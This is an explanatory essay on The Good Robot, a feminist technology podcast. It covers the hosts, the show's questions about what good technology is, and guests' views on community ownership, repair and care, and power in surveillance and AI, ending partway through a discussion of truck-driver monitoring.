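# What Makes Technology Good: The Guiding Question of The Good Robot Podcast

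## The podcast and the three questions it asks

*The Good Robot* is a podcast about feminism and technology. Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney, both researchers at the University of Cambridge at the time, started it in 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic. They built it around three questions for their guests: what good technology is, whether it is possible, and how feminism can help people work towards it. Most episodes are interviews of about half an hour. The hosts also post transcripts on the show's website for people who find reading easier than listening.

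Both hosts came to the subject from outside engineering. Drage worked in financial technology and helped found an online business selling Spanish ham. She then took a doctorate from the universities of Bologna and Granada and became a specialist in women's science fiction. McInerney, a New Zealander, wrote her thesis on women's hunger strikes in prisons and immigration detention centres. Her surname appears as Mackereth in the early episodes and on the launch page, *The Good Robot Podcast*, from the University of Cambridge Department of Politics and International Studies. Both hosts held posts at Cambridge's Centre for Gender Studies and worked with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the university's AI research centre.

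The podcast's first funding came from Christina Gaw, a donor who supported a wider Gender and Technology project at the two centres. Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, funded the podcast later. The Gaw project aimed to turn gender scholarship into practical tools for AI companies and to let the companies' methods inform the scholars. The podcast grew out of this attempt to work with industry, which helps explain why its hosts ask what good technology would be, even though many of their guests would rather discuss what is wrong with bad technology.

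The podcast's audience is respectable for an academic show but small by commercial standards. By February 2024, listeners in more than 30 countries had downloaded episodes over 55,000 times, according to Gates Cambridge's *Why technology needs feminism* (2024). The directory podm8 lists about 80 episodes up to that month, for an average of roughly 700 downloads each. Another directory, Podurama's *The Good Robot podcast*, numbers the June 2, 2026 episode as the 120th, and Moon FM's *The Good Robot* lists seven more up to November 10.

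### A title meant as a provocation

The wording of the third question has changed slightly. In the 2021 trailer for The Good Robot, McInerney asked what feminism "has to say" about good technology. The later version, how feminism can help us work towards it, calls for a contribution rather than a comment. It also assumes that there is something to work towards, although a guest can answer no to the second question.

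The hosts call the podcast's title a provocation. The University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies' *The Good Robot Podcast on Gender, Feminism and Technology* explains that the phrase "Good Robot" should make people wonder whether good technology is possible at all, and whose idea of "good" prevails when people talk about technology. In an early episode, the Buddhist monk Tenzin Priyadarshi, who runs an ethics centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discussed why self-driving cars from Asia and those from Europe and America prioritise the safety of different road users. Each car might count as safe by its makers' standard, but somebody still had to decide whose safety came first, and simply calling a car "good" hides that decision.

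Some guests dislike the question. *Good tech with Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney* (Byford, Drage and McInerney, 2024), an interview on the Machine Ethics Podcast, discusses the complaint that it sets up an unhealthy choice between good and bad. Drage and McInerney, who host The Good Robot, once ran a workshop in Berlin on how thinking in terms of "good technology" limits people, and made a bonus episode there. McInerney replies to the complaint that goodness and badness each come in many kinds, so two people can differ about which technology is good without either being mistaken. This answers the complaint but leaves open what to do when two people's goods conflict, as they do at a road junction.

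### The ideas behind the questions

The hosts use "feminism" broadly. In the trailer Drage called it a matter of common sense in a world where imbalances of power still lead to killing, violence and discrimination. On that definition, feminism begins with women's position and extends to race, class, disability and any other ranking that determines who benefits from a technology and who gets hurt. The hosts ask guests what the word means to them, and the answers vary a good deal. Friederike von Franqué, a policy adviser at Wikimedia Germany, which supports the German-language Wikipedia, calls her work feminist because it involves looking for the content "that is not already there and that should be there". Her example, in The Good Robot's *The Future of Data Centers and Digital Sovereignty with Friederike von Franque*, is adding databases of Nazi victims to Wikidata, Wikimedia's store of structured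 facts, so that forgotten people get back their names and histories. She also counts long-term thinking about the public good as feminist, "for me, at least".

A sceptic could fairly object that many people who would never call themselves feminists care about the long term. The definition is so broad that it sometimes fails to distinguish feminist views from others. The question about power, meaning who decided, who gains and who was absent, makes it more distinctive. The hosts' other borrowed ideas are mostly ways of asking that question more precisely.

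One of them is intersectionality, the idea that forms of disadvantage such as racism and sexism combine, so that studying each alone misses some of the harm. Lisa Nakamura, a professor at the University of Michigan, discussed the digital labour of women of colour on the show in February 2026. In the episode notes for *The Good Robot*, McInerney and Drage mention the Navajo women who worked in semiconductor manufacturing. A history of women in computing could easily leave these women out, and so could a history of Native American labour that focused on men, but someone who asks about sex and race together would notice them.

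Anti-racism here means looking for racism in institutions and ideas as well as in personal prejudice, and working against it. Critical theory means asking where a seemingly neutral concept came from and whose interests it has served. Stephen Cave, the philosopher who directs the Leverhulme Centre, practised both in the March 2026 Good Robot episode *The Mythology of AI with Stephen Cave*, which analyses each of the two words in "artificial intelligence".

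The anti-racist part concerns "intelligence". Eugenicists, who wanted to control human breeding, developed the idea as a way to rank people by supposed fitness, and the episode traces it through standardised testing to present-day AI. The critical-theory part concerns "artificial". Cave argues, roughly, that for most of the last two thousand years English speakers and their forebears called the things people make "the arts", and opposed them to nature. From the seventeenth century, in his account, writers such as Francis Bacon hoped for religious reasons that the arts might rebuild something like Eden on earth. European colonists then justified taking inhabited land by claiming that their superior arts would "properly" cultivate it. Cave also draws on the philosopher Val Plumwood, who ties artificial and natural to other pairs, including civilised and savage, male and female, and reason and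 emotion, each with a favoured side.

This history of a word is ugly, but it does not by itself make today's software harmful. Cave connects the two by arguing that the old association of engineering with men feeds a culture of doubt about women's abilities, which discourages them from entering AI and holds them back once they are in it. Evidence about the present could support or undermine that claim. Cave answered the second question with a plain yes and praised sewers, so he is not opposed to technology in general.

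Drage adds the principle that all knowledge is "situated", meaning that people know things from a particular place and time and with particular interests. She concludes that no company can make its technology neutral, and that companies would do better to state their politics and let customers choose. In the same interview she praised a paper on "algorithmic reparations", which argues that systems should openly favour the groups that fared worst under past distributions of power. She would still prefer a company that rejected this idea outright to one that claimed to have no politics.

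### Two forms of the question, and a glucose monitor

In a March 2024 episode of The Good Robot, Drage explained that "What is good technology?" can be a question about what "good" means, what politics a good technology would have and what it would not do, or it can be a request for an example. The hosts first asked it in the abstract, but by 2024 they were more often asking for a particular object.

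The two forms produce very different conversations. McInerney's abstract answer is that good technology helps people live "more freely and more expansively" and pushes towards a world without borders or prisons. Ben Byford, who hosts the Machine Ethics Podcast, remarked that this assumes a destination. She agreed that it was deeply political, and added that she distrusts any story in which progress is inevitable. Her parents, for example, remember New Zealanders of the 1950s and 1960s as more welcoming to immigrants than the next generation. Someone who thinks borders do some good will reject her standard, but might still agree with her about a medical device.

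Drage brings up the wearable blood glucose monitor, which people with type 1 diabetes use to track their blood sugar and keep it within safe limits. Some guests name their own monitor when asked for an example of a good technology. Drage adds that it is good only if it works, has its cap on, and has not fallen off. A colleague of the hosts who has diabetes also points out that the companies behind the technologies that keep her alive make other products she opposes, because she thinks those products push people to count calories and promote eating disorders.

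Her objection is to the firm that makes the monitor, not to how well it reads her blood sugar. Using the monitor ties her to the firm, and she cannot take the usual step of no longer buying it, because she needs it to live. The hosts call this tie complicity, meaning that even a useful technology connects its user to harms in how people make, sell or run it. Drage concludes, "There is no perfect technology. There are only ideas and compromises and politics."

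A technology can be good without being perfect, so this is not a no to the second question, and the hosts still call things good after listing what is wrong with them. Drage loves her Dyson Airwrap, a hair styler that shapes hair without overheating it, but objects to Dyson's move to Singapore and to the instalment loan she used to buy it. Her Tangle Teezer hairbrush is plastic, and she keeps losing them. McInerney chose knitting needles, a very simple tool, but acknowledged that wool is an animal product and that she eats few animal products. She also relies on Google Calendar, and therefore on Google. Drage's whisk came closest to being harmless, but McInerney reminded her of a story in which somebody was bullied with one.

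These examples are partly jokes, but they reveal a weakness in the idea. The word "complicit" applies to both a plastic hairbrush and a firm that, according to the colleague, encourages eating disorders. If every object is complicit, knowing that a particular object is complicit does not help anyone decide whether to use it. To decide, people would need a way to weigh the harms, and they would need to ask whether the user has an alternative and whether the maker could act differently. The hosts do not offer a way to weigh harms. McInerney comes closest when she borrows the phrase "non-reformist reforms" from the writers Gracie Mae Bradley and Luke de Noronha to describe changes that improve matters without supporting an unjust system.

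Drage's approach is more a matter of temperament. She wants to keep some enchantment with tools while knowing their drawbacks. In the conversation that Byford and colleagues recorded, she gives the example of Descript, editing software that deletes a stretch of video when the user deletes the matching line of transcript. She finds this magical, but suspects that it takes more of her time than before, since the show no longer has an editor and she does the work herself.

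### The 2024 book

In February 2024 Bloomsbury published *The Good Robot: Why Technology Needs Feminism*, which Drage and McInerney edited. It is a collection of essays of about 2,000 words each, and the editors asked every author for a title beginning "Good technology". The titles include "Good Technology Challenges Power", "Good Technology Is Earthly" and "Good Technology Is Free, at Least for a Moment". Drage replaced words such as "ontology" and "epistemology" with phrases such as "forms of being" and "forms of knowing". Sinjin Li drew the illustrations.

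The book has five parts. The first, "Good Relations", contains the more philosophical pieces on how people might live with technology and with one another. "Good Systems" covers infrastructure, law and changes in the industry, and "Good Visions" covers the stories people tell about technology. The last part, "Good Rebellions", is by authors who doubt the whole enterprise or want to change it from outside. McInerney's favourite piece in that part is by the filmmaker Frances Negrón-Muntaner, who used a decommissioned cash machine for an art project in Puerto Rico and asked people what they valued.

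The contributors give a range of answers. According to The Good Robot's website, good technology means more inclusive AI for some and getting off social media for others, including Jack Halberstam. The volume includes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, as well as people whom large technology companies had fired. But it isn't a survey of opinion. Nearly all the contributors had already been guests on the podcast, most of them in its first batch of episodes, and Drage calls them "our heroines, our heroes". The hosts picked people they admired, who then agreed to appear on a feminist show. The number of contributors who think good technology is possible would therefore reflect the guest list more than the views of feminists or technologists at large.

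### The show in 2026

McInerney has since left the podcast. The Cave episode of March 10, 2026 is the latest that clearly has her as host. In the podcast's May 19 episode, *The Battle Over Data Centers with Tara Merk*, Drage said "Kerry's gone, very sadly" and gave no reason. McInerney now lectures in AI at the University of Auckland's School of Computer Science and is still an associate fellow at the Leverhulme Centre, according to *Dr Kerry McInerney*, a conference speaker page. She told the University of Auckland's *Take 10 with... Kerry McInerney* that she wants people to feel able to use or refuse AI without thinking others have already made the choice for them.

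Drage asked Merk how "feminist or pro-justice ways of thinking" could help. The wording may be just a passing variation, since two weeks earlier she had asked von Franqué only about "feminist ideas", and Cave had already spoken of "pro-justice" AI in March. But it fits the hosts' broad definition of feminism, and it makes the question easier to answer for guests who care about fairness but would hesitate over the label "feminist".

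The podcast's subjects have changed more than the wording of its questions. From April 2026, Drage's guests talked about low-cost microscopes, community-owned data centres and technology that local groups design for themselves. From the end of June, they talked mostly about disability, including cochlear implants in India and wheelchair users in Russian cities. The November 10 episode returned to social media, and in it the journalist Raphael Hernandes discussed a network of far-right Facebook groups with more than 600,000 members.

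## The view that good technology is possible when people shape it

Several guests on The Good Robot argue that good technology is possible as long as the people who use it or live beside it help to shape it. Some want users to take part in the design, and some want users to own the result. Researchers who study disability add that good technology also requires care, the work of sustaining people and things, because somebody has to keep a technology running long after its makers have finished with it.

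The conditions make up for one another's weaknesses. A design workshop gives people influence for an afternoon, while owners can change the technology years later. Owning a device is little use if it breaks and nobody nearby can repair it. The guests can also point to real examples, including a kayak for blind paddlers, a microscope that anyone may copy and a German computing cooperative that lasted half a century.

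### A say in the design

Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist whom Google had fired from its AI ethics team, doubted that people would ever agree on what "good" means. In The Good Robot's *Margaret Mitchell on Large Language Models and Misogyny in Tech* (2022), she said instead that AI that assists people is better than AI that replaces them. Her main reason was bias, or systematic differences in how a system treats groups of people. AI models pick up prejudices from their training data, and in 2022 she saw no way to train them to behave fairly. If such models replaced people across the board, they would do the most harm to groups that already fare badly. She wanted developers to start from what would help women or people of colour, for example, and build towards that.

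An assistant can also be biased, but a person might still notice its mistakes and overrule it. That advantage depends on whether the person has the time and authority to disagree.

Mitchell also wants people to have rights over their own words and pictures in training data, so that they can consent to or contest their use. Once a dataset has spread to private computers, nobody can remove a photograph from every copy. She therefore suggested central repositories where researchers could work with the data without downloading it, and where people could ask to have their entries removed. She acknowledged that this makes it somewhat harder for researchers to repeat experiments or compare systems on the same data.

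Rights of this kind let people withdraw from a system but not decide what it is for. Participatory design aims to let them decide that too. It means designing a technology with the people who will use it or be affected by it, and giving them a say in the decisions.

Dave Griffiths runs Then Try This, a non-profit research group in Cornwall, with his partner Amber. In The Good Robot's *Community Technology is the Future with Dave Griffiths*, he described the Sonic Kayak, which has an underwater microphone and sensors for water temperature and cloudiness, and plays the readings as sound while the kayak moves. The team first built it for kayakers who wanted to collect data on estuaries, which scientists find hard to monitor. A local group that takes people with sight loss kayaking then realised that the sounds could help its members paddle alone. The testers' first request was for silence when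 nothing was changing, so that they could listen to their own thoughts.

Griffiths's team worked in much the same way on a computer game about how disease spreads among friends. They asked people from iSight Cornwall, a sight-loss charity, how they play games and what the pandemic had been like for them, then built a prototype for them to try. The game has a button that describes where things are around the player by clock position, such as a plant at twelve o'clock and a friend at three, and gives their distances in paces.

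This is Griffiths's own account, and he gave no figures on how many people use the kayaks or the game. Still, a sighted designer would probably have added sound rather than taken it away. The blind paddlers had no part in the original idea for the kayak, which also suggests that people can join late and still change a design. Griffiths thinks people are happy to contribute because his group shares ownership. "If people have ownership over something, they trust it," he said. The group claims no exclusive rights to what it makes and invites community members to co-author its papers.

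### Owning the data centre

Tara Merk, a researcher at the CNRS in Paris, takes ownership more literally. In May 2026 she told The Good Robot that technology is good when its makers design it for the people it serves and answer to them. She thinks users should have a say in how it collects data, how certain features work and how accessible it is. She sees ownership as a way to secure this, because owners have the right to decide what a thing is for and who may use it. By contrast, someone who dislikes a social media company's decision to stop fact-checking may feel that the only option is to leave.

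Merk's main example is the data centre, a room or building that houses computing equipment. Citing McKinsey, she said that large cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft control 30 to 40% of the market, and smaller cloud providers and AI companies another 20%. Most of the rest is co-location, in which one company owns the building and rents space to others. Universities, museums, small businesses and other independent operators have around 10%. She concluded that cloud and AI companies hold more than half of the market, and she expects the big providers to pass 60% by 2030.

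At the low end of her range, the cloud and AI companies' total is exactly half. The shares also depend on whether a rented hall is counted as the landlord's or the tenant's, because a cloud company can be a tenant too. Neither point weakens her argument much, since even at the lower figure a fairly small group of companies has great power over who gets computing capacity and on what terms.

Merk and her colleagues have run workshops, mostly in Germany and elsewhere in Europe, to find out what a community-owned data centre might look like. In the cooperative version, local residents would become members and shareholders with a say over strategy. They could decide whether the machines should train AI models, mine Bitcoin or host a town's public services, and whether everyone in the postcode should get an email address. Some participants imagined a glass building, or using waste heat to warm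 a pool, a sauna or greenhouses. Others asked why a solar-powered centre should not switch off at sunset. Since a hospital needs its records overnight, while an archive could go offline until morning, members would have to agree on which services matter before they could choose a power supply.

Merk offers German wind turbines as a precedent. In several towns, she said, residents first objected that turbines were ugly or ruined the view, then became co-owners, received part of the income and in some cases bought the electricity. Some grew proud of "their" turbine. She named no towns, and the comparison is imperfect. A turbine produces electricity, which everyone nearby already buys, while a data centre uses electricity that the town might want and may mostly serve people elsewhere. Its neighbours would need some other benefit, which may be why the workshops produced so many ideas for using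 the heat.

Merk is also studying a German data centre group that ran as a cooperative for more than 50 years and served a network of cooperative banks, the Volks- und Raiffeisenbanken. Despite that long history, it lost its cooperative status in 2015 when it merged with a group in southern Germany that did the same work but was not a cooperative. Merk is trying to find out why this happened and whether a different policy could have prevented it. The case is better evidence than the turbines, because banks need their computers to work every day and this cooperative served them for decades. But banks have steady budgets and similar needs, unlike people who merely live near the same building.

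### Frugal tech and a microscope

People can also gain control of a technology by copying its design. In *Enough of the billionaires and their big tech* (The Guardian, 2025), Drage describes what she calls "frugal tech", useful, low-cost technology that people make by doing more with less. She argues that billionaires have persuaded the public that innovation has to be expensive and hard to build. Her counterexamples include low-cost sensors in the Niger Delta, which help residents decide when to keep children indoors because of oil pollution, and Chris Conder, a Lancashire farmer who dug in her own fibre-optic cables and inspired a community broadband organisation.

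Drage's article also praises the OpenFlexure microscope. Its builders 3D-print the intricate mechanical parts and buy the motors and electronics off the shelf. She wrote that microscopes can cost millions of pounds and that this one costs next to nothing, which overstates the usual gap. Crookes, in *OpenFlexure Microscope*, put the price of a decent research microscope with a motorised stage at upwards of £30,000. Richard Bowman, the physicist who leads the project, said in The Good Robot's *The Revolutionary Microscopes Powering Global Tech Equality with Richard Bowman* that the parts cost a couple of hundred pounds, against £50,000 for an ordinary motorised microscope. By his figures the difference is still more than a hundredfold, although they compare the price of parts with the price of a finished instrument. He does not claim that the two are equal, but says that his is good enough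 for a huge number of uses.

Bowman told Drage that technology itself is perhaps fairly neutral. She objected that lithium mining can cut local people off from water, so a device's materials are already political. He replied that he counts the mining as part of how people make a technology, since an atom of lithium makes no moral judgements. They disagree less than it seems, because both would hold the mining company responsible. Bowman cares most about who has control, and he wants it to be the people who make and use the microscope.

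The licence gives them that control because anyone may copy or change the design, and anyone who develops it further must release the new version on the same terms. Universities normally own what their staff invent, and would usually patent a device like this and license it to a company. Bowman's team released the design in small steps, with contributors at several universities, so no single university ever had a finished, valuable product it could keep to itself.

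The British team also discovered some of its own assumptions by working with engineers in Tanzania. The power there is on for 99% of the day, but it can cut out briefly when the supply switches from the mains to a generator. That is enough to ruin a 12-hour print, so the Tanzanian engineers bought a backup battery. Scanning a slide can take an hour, so the microscope has to work without an internet connection. Bowman firmly rejects the suggestion that his team has made something "good enough for Africa", because medical equipment should meet the same standard everywhere.

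According to Open.Make (2023), people had built or used the microscope on every continent and in at least 40 countries. Its developers considered it 80 to 90% of the way to a finished product and were testing whether it could diagnose malaria. In April 2026 Bowman said it still had no approval for medical use and companies were probably a couple of years away from selling it for that. Making a copy is cheap, but an open licence does not fund the work of proving that each copy is reliable enough to diagnose a disease.

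### Keeping it working

Users of cochlear implants have no such freedom to repair their devices. A surgeon places part of the implant in the inner ear, and an external processor turns sound into signals for it. Michele Friedner, an anthropologist at the University of Chicago, discussed the devices in the June 2026 Good Robot episode *Fugitive Sensing with Michele Friedner*. In 2014, India extended a programme of aids for disabled people to cover implants for children living below the poverty line. Friedner (2023) calls this focus on the poorest families remarkable. But she argues, based on interviews and observation, that health workers who see the implant as the solution to deafness ignore the complex work of maintaining it.

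One of the children she studied received an implant at age five, but it broke, leaving the child without access to either spoken or signed language, according to Wang, a University of Chicago news officer. Friedner wrote in Sapiens, an anthropology magazine, that only the manufacturers' own facilities can repair the implants, so wearers depend completely on the companies.

On the day of the operation, that child would have looked like a success for inclusion. Sign language would have given the child another way to communicate when the device failed. Friedner's own alternative is "fugitive sensing", in which families use touch and the other senses as well as hearing.

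Kelly Fritsch and Anne McGuire, who appeared in two episodes in September 2026, study upkeep in buildings and public transport. *Broken Worlds, Disabled Kin* (Fritsch and McGuire, 2026) describes a talk on disability and technology at the University of Toronto. The organisers arrived to find that the button for the accessible door was broken, so people held the doors open and guided one another in. Fritsch and McGuire conclude that people, rather than the button alone, make a door accessible by installing the button, repairing it and, if necessary, opening the door themselves.

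Fritsch and McGuire cite a 2017 study which found that lifts in New York's subway broke down 53 times a year on average. In an audit the same year, the city's comptroller found that the transport authority had missed some scheduled maintenance on nearly 80% of the lifts and escalators in the sample. When a lift is broken, people who depend on it can't use the station, even if it is officially accessible. Training matters as well as repair. According to the notes on Moon FM for an October 2026 episode with Chelsey Carter, a public health scholar at Yale, devices that let people with the nerve disease ALS communicate through eye movements can fail when users get no training or support.

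But care is not the whole explanation, because good design can reduce how much care a technology needs. Fritsch and McGuire also quote the writer Ellis Avery on a subway ramp that is too narrow for comfort but needs no electricity and never breaks down. A shortage of repair staff is therefore sometimes a reason to build something simpler. Care also takes a toll on the people who provide it. In Chicago, Fritsch could board some trains only after a worker left the ticket booth and fetched a heavy ramp from a locked box, and many of those workers had knee or wrist braces themselves.

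### Neighbours, money and scale

Merk admits that "community" is "a big word", and the group she means changes as she defines good technology. In her interview with The Good Robot, she spoke at first of "the people it serves" and at the end of "the people affected by it". For a data centre these are often different people, since the customers may live on another continent while the neighbours put up with the lorries and share their water supply. Friederike von Franqué of Wikimedia Germany told The Good Robot that residents of Frankfurt complained about the huge data centres being built behind their homes, and that the city ran short of electricity, water and space. If the neighbours had held voting shares, they might well have refused buildings that people elsewhere rely on.

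Merk replies that who counts as the community depends on the place and its laws. A colleague of hers who works on indigenous land rights in Mexico would define it differently from someone in Berlin. That is sensible, but it means people have to decide who belongs before they can use ownership to settle other questions. Shares are also a problem, because people who cannot afford one may live just as close to the building as those who can.

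Participants in Merk's workshops usually got stuck on money, and often proposed that the public sector should help. Von Franqué has a more specific proposal: the state should be the first client of community-minded data centre providers, set requirements for energy and working conditions, and have outsiders check them. She does not want the state to run commercial data centres itself, because it is sometimes bad at business. Her model is Stockholm, where the city laid fibre-optic cable even to remote homes and rented it to competing companies, which she says has made internet access fast and cheap. A public client would give a provider steady income, but it answers to a whole city or country, so people living next to a data centre could again be outvoted.

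Upkeep may be even harder to fund than construction. CIICA (2026) published an account by a parent in India who put the price of a cochlear implant at 600,000 to more than a million rupees per ear and needed charities and individual donors to help pay for it. Scientific American describes a programme in Vietnam that promises children regular upgrades until adulthood, but it covers only ten of them. Bowman and his colleagues have founded a charity, the Humanitarian Technology Trust, so that the microscope no longer has to depend on university research projects.

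None of these projects could replace the largest data centres. The microscope spread to 40 countries because a design costs almost nothing to copy, but training a large AI model takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, which an open licence doesn't provide. The idea of networks of small centres that share their capacity came out of Merk's workshops. Such networks would suit storage and websites better than training, which requires machines to exchange data constantly. Small centres can also be worse than large ones. Von Franqué agrees with the big cloud companies that a badly managed public data centre has poor security.

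The guests reply that most people do not need so much computing, a point Drage made to Merk. Von Franqué would let the giant cloud companies, or hyperscalers, keep operating alongside the community centres. She also thinks that structured databases such as Wikidata could answer many questions more consistently than generative AI, and with less computing power. A database can do this when somebody has already entered the answer, but it cannot draft a letter, and von Franqué accepts that generative AI is better with language.

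Wikipedia would be a good test of how far a non-profit can go. Von Franqué said that it runs on American hyperscalers, but the reading list for her episode, which Moon FM reproduces, includes a Wikimedia Europe article called "Wikipedia Is Running On Its Own Metal". If the title is right, a non-profit already serves a worldwide public on its own servers, although its readers do not vote on how it runs them.

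## The view that power matters more than goodness

Other guests on The Good Robot think that asking whether a technology is good distracts people from asking who has power over whom. Jack Halberstam, a professor of gender studies and English at Columbia University, made this case in 2021. He called "good technology" too broad a term, since technology can mean anything from a knife and fork to the internet, and any of it could be good or bad. He thought technology had also failed to bring the cleaner environment and more equal society that once seemed possible. To him, the only good technology left was one that serves social justice and social transformation, and he also wanted it to rest on sound environmental practice.

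Halberstam dislikes the word but still sets a demanding standard for using it. On a strict reading, a glucose monitor would not qualify, because it keeps its wearer alive without transforming society. He probably didn't have such devices in mind, since most of his examples are systems that identify people, sort them or collect their data. His argument is strongest for those systems.

Halberstam described software that he said some people at Google were developing to rate films and other media on how they represent women and trans people. He thought the intention was good, because media companies would get clear figures on how badly they were doing. But a film could score well because a woman appears alone on screen 59 times, even if she spends them all talking about her boyfriend. The count would be correct, but the idea behind it would still be poor. Halberstam wants feminist and queer scholars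 to change that idea while the software is still being developed, since they can't add a better one afterwards.

### The airport scanner

Halberstam makes a similar argument about airport body scanners, where more is at stake for the person being scanned. The scanners are meant to find concealed weapons, but he says they work with two categories, pink and blue. He is, in his own words, "ambiguously gendered", so they keep detecting a mismatch and single him out because of his gender presentation. Staff always tell him there is a problem in the crotch area, and on his last three trips through a scanner they were unsure whether a man or a woman should pat him down.

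Engineers could respond by adding categories, or by comparing every passenger with the same outline. Halberstam agrees that the technology needs to be completely rebuilt, but he also asks what the scanner is for, and whether feminists want to support a network of gender-recognition devices at all. He takes this question from the trans theorist Dean Spade. Trans people often have trouble changing the gender on a driving licence, and most of the debate is about how to make that easier. Spade asks why the state needs to know anyone's gender. If it has no good reason, nobody should be using a machine to read gender, even one that does it perfectly.

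At the airport, Spade's question has a fairly easy answer, and it favours Halberstam. Security staff do not need to know a passenger's gender to find a gun. They may want to know it to decide who should do the pat-down, but they could ask. It is harder to say whether airports should scan people at all. Halberstam said that the scanners have nothing to do with keeping passengers safe and serve to shore up the border and target people of colour. He offered no evidence that they miss weapons, and his own experience could not show it, since a machine that wrongly stops one traveller may still find a weapon on another. His argument does not need this claim, because even a scanner that reliably finds weapons should not sort people by gender if it can work without doing so.

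Drage brought up the British government's passport photo checker, which she had used for her own passport. She said it was "only half as good" at authenticating Black women's photos as white men's. That could mean it accepted their photos half as often, or that it made mistakes twice as often, which might be a much smaller gap. Most people would want either problem fixed. Halberstam replied that people need a different approach to security and biometric identification, and should not be "drawn into a debate about better technology". He would rather people got better at evading recognition than have the technology improve.

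This is hard on a woman whose application is stuck, because she needs a passport now. Fixing the checker would not stop anyone from also asking the larger question. Halberstam's reply works only if the repair tends to distract people from that question.

In The Good Robot's *Os Keyes on Avoiding Universalism and Silver Bullets in Tech Design*, Os Keyes gives some reasons to think that power matters more than goodness. Keyes, a former industry data scientist who was then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, argues that campaigners who ask for "fair" facial recognition turn the matter into a technical problem and cast the technology industry as the rescuer. They also accept that a face reveals who somebody is, and they leave the cameras in place. Worse, they give companies an excuse to collect more surveillance data and call it anti-racism. This last point is the most concrete,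 because an obvious way to improve a system that fails Black women is to gather more pictures of them.

Keyes and two colleagues also satirised the subject in a 2019 paper whose title describes improving "an algorithmic system for turning the elderly into high-nutrient slurry". Nobody would want such a system, even if it were made fairer by giving every pensioner an equal chance of becoming slurry.

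### Good for whom?

Alex Hanna objected to the word "good". A sociologist, she worked on ethical AI at Google before becoming director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by her former boss Timnit Gebru. According to the notes to The Good Robot's *Vague AI Ethics Principles and why Automatic Gender Recognition is Nonsense* (2022), she argued that the "good" in "good tech" lets people avoid politics when they try to steer technology towards justice. For example, a company can announce a programme of "AI for good" without saying who will benefit, and few people will object. If it announced AI for higher wages or for open borders, some of its customers would object and it would have to defend a position.

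Catherine D'Ignazio, who directs the Data + Feminism Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made much the same complaint on The Good Robot. When she hears the word "good", she first asks "whose good". In *Data Feminism*, written with Lauren Klein, she argues that people who talk about "data science for good" without naming the beneficiaries usually end up meaning good for the dominant social group. She asks why they can't say "justice" instead.

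She also explains how companies settle the question by default. Collecting and storing data is expensive, as is employing people who can use it, so the organisations that can pay decide what the data is for. Those are mostly companies, which answer to shareholders, who measure success in profit. D'Ignazio sees a conflict between what is good for a corporation and what is good for people, and she does not think better intentions inside the company can resolve it.

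D'Ignazio thinks good technology "challenges power", a phrase from the title of her essay in the hosts' book. Her best example is the work of María Salguero, who collects records of femicides, or gender-based killings, in Mexico. Groups across Latin America do the same with few resources, working from news reports. Some produce figures to set against the government's, and some display the data in public, for instance by painting the names of the dead across a square. D'Ignazio's team has interviewed these activists and is designing tools with them. Although a list compiled from newspapers is not advanced technology, she values it for who makes it and what they can demand with it.

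But these activists want more people on record, which seems to conflict with Halberstam's wish to make people harder to record. D'Ignazio also admires the artist Mimi Onuoha, who displays a filing cabinet of empty folders, each labelled with a kind of data that nobody collects. One folder is for trans people killed or injured in hate crimes. To fill it, somebody would have to record that the victims were trans, and Spade doubts the state should know that sort of thing. The two positions are compatible if what matters is who keeps the record and what they can do with it. A government that collected the same facts as the activists could use them to turn people back at a border, which the activists have no power to do. D'Ignazio's wish for official bodies to take responsibility for missing data therefore carries a risk that the activists' own lists mostly avoid.

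"Justice" is also a less precise replacement for "good" than its supporters suggest. People disagree about what is just, and a border official may sincerely believe that strict checks are just. Still, people who use the word have to say who is being wronged, which can start an argument they would not have had if they had asked only what is good.

Keyes declines to list the features of a good technology, because any list would depend on who wrote it and where. Keyes cares more about how people make a technology. On this view, no technology made by exploiting people can be feminist, even if its purpose is. Keyes also distrusts universal solutions, and guesses that anyone who builds a product for a billion users is probably letting down at least 75% of them. The figure is rhetorical, and Keyes concedes that people sometimes need common standards to connect different places. Keyes still prefers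 small, local design, because people who make something for one community can find out whom it fails.

### Data labellers and truck drivers

Keyes's rule about exploitation covers people the user never meets. Keyes says a remedy for facial recognition is inadequate if it ignores the workers who label the data on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

The journalist Karen Hao investigated such workers as part of a series on AI colonialism for MIT Technology Review. McInerney (as Mackereth, 2022) interviewed her about the series in *Karen Hao on AI Colonialism and Changing the Stories We Tell*. The idea of AI colonialism is that AI companies repeat colonial patterns by drawing labour, data and resources from poorer places for the profit of richer ones. Hao named Google, Facebook and Microsoft among the new empires. In her account, they take data that is not theirs, use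 it to build systems, and then apply those systems to the same populations on the company's terms. She added that this is not as violent as past colonialism.

Her four stories covered what she called digital apartheid in South Africa, the exploitation of data labellers in Venezuela, resistance by gig workers in Jakarta, and Indigenous people's control of their own data in New Zealand. The idea came from a case she never used. At a small workshop, someone who worked on AI in health care told her about British and American companies that had moved into African countries and sincerely wanted to improve access to care. But many of those countries had no laws on how the companies should handle patients' data, and no legal support for patients if something went wrong. The companies got data and a test case that would help them sell to richer countries.

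Hao then planned the series as a progression from extraction through exploitation and resistance to liberation, and looked for stories to fit each stage. The series is readable, but it is a weak test of her argument because a reporter who looks for exploitation will probably find some. She also gave no wages for the Venezuelan labellers in the interview, and figures from 2022 would not show what data workers earn today anyway. Her stronger claim is that the people who supply the data and labour have little control over what the largest systems do, because only a few companies can afford to build them.

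Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist then at the Mozilla Foundation, applies the point to undersea internet cables. In The Good Robot's *Changing Computing Cultures with Abeba Birhane*, she said that a handful of corporations, including Facebook and Google, are laying the cables that bring the internet to Africa. African countries may object, but refusing a connection is difficult when they lack the resources to build their own. Birhane also praised Māori people who gathered their own voice recordings and built speech tools for their community. Like D'Ignazio, she thinks good technology shifts power towards those who have least.

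The podcast's most detailed evidence about work comes from Karen Levy, a sociologist and lawyer at Cornell University who spent ten years studying American truck drivers. She discussed them in the 2023 episode *Worker Surveillance and the US Trucking Industry with Karen Levy*. To stop exhausted people from driving longer than the law allows, the US government requires long-haul trucks to carry an electronic logging device, which records when and where the driver is driving.

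Levy found that the device made much more surveillance possible. Employers added systems that track speed, braking, fuel use and how often drivers check their mirrors. Some point a camera at the driver's face or use wearable sensors to track heart rate and brainwaves. Insurance companies and firms that lease parking spaces are also interested in the data.

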